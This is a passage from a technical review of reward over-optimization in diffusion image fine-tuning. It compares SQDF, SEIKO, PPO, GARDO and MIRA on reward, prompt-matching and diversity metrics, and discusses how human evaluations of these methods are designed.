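As the reward rises, images can stop matching their prompts or start to look alike. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the first problem semantic collapse and the second diversity collapse. To detect semantic collapse, they score the images with preference models, such as ImageReward, that were not used as the training reward. To detect diversity collapse, they measure the average distance between pairs of images with LPIPS and with DreamSim, a newer measure of visual similarity.

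In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the aesthetic score while limiting how many images the true scorer could rate. All the methods included a KL penalty:

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (PPO) | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap (reward backpropagation) | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap (Kang and colleagues) | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

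(For LPIPS and DreamSim, higher means more variety.)

The policy gradient and SEIKO both scored badly on ImageReward, but SEIKO lost much more variety. Measuring only the distance between images could miss the policy gradient's failure, since unrelated or broken images can also differ greatly from one another. SEIKO's collapse is further evidence that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee protection against over-optimizing the reward.

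Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, trains each denoising step with the gradient of the reward for the predicted clean image. In the standard steering method, that prediction is a blurry average, so they replace it with the output of a consistency model, a network that turns a noisy image into a sharp one in a single pass. They also discount the reward for early steps, where the prediction is least reliable. If the discount were 0.9 per step, the first of 50 steps would count about 0.6 percent as much as the last.

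A third change is a buffer of earlier images, which lets training reuse rare, high-reward examples. Removing the buffer raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 but lowered the DreamSim distance from 0.58 to 0.56. Removing the discount also raised the final aesthetic score, but the images were less varied and matched their prompts less well. SQDF therefore gives up some reward to preserve variety and the match to prompts, and it needs a consistency model for the generator.

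GARDO encourages variety by multiplying the advantage of each image that scores above its group's average by the image's distance from the most similar one in the group. An image with an advantage of 1.2 and a distance of 0.3 would end up with an advantage of 0.36, while one with the same advantage and a distance of 0.6 would end up with 0.72. GARDO doesn't adjust below-average images this way, so the model isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad. This method raised the diversity score from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's 21.8. But training and evaluation both measure distances between image features, so the score may overstate the gain in variety that a person would see.

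These distances don't show whether users mind the loss, which probably depends on how they use the generator. Suppose a user likes 30 percent of a model's images. If four images for a prompt are independent, the chance that the user likes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If reward training raises the rate to 50 percent but makes the four images nearly identical, the chance of liking at least one is only about 50 percent. The trained model is better for someone who generates one image and worse for someone who wants four to choose from. A survey that shows one image from each model would measure only the improvement.

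### Comparing steering with fine-tuning

A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning would bring both to the same reward and then ask people which images they prefer. Each of the studies above does part of this. Wang and colleagues matched the reward and asked people, but both of their methods were fine-tuning. At the same OCR reward of 0.87, people chose GDRO's images for quality nearly twice as often as Flow-GRPO's, so two models with equal rewards can differ greatly in how much image quality they lost during fine-tuning.

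Zhai and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning, but GPT-4o was the judge and the rewards were not equal. With the aesthetic score as the reward and simple animal prompts, GPT-4o preferred MIRA, the steering method, to DDPO 60 percent of the time and to Diffusion-DPO 62 percent of the time, with standard errors of about 5 points. When prompts combined an animal with an object, it preferred MIRA to DDPO only 55 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. MIRA also needs 50 ordinary sampling runs per image, while the fine-tuned models need one.

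It also matters who judges the images. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) separates its training reward from its held-out scores and evaluates text accuracy and visual quality separately, which is good practice. But its human evaluation relied on one of the paper's authors, who may have recognized which method made which image.
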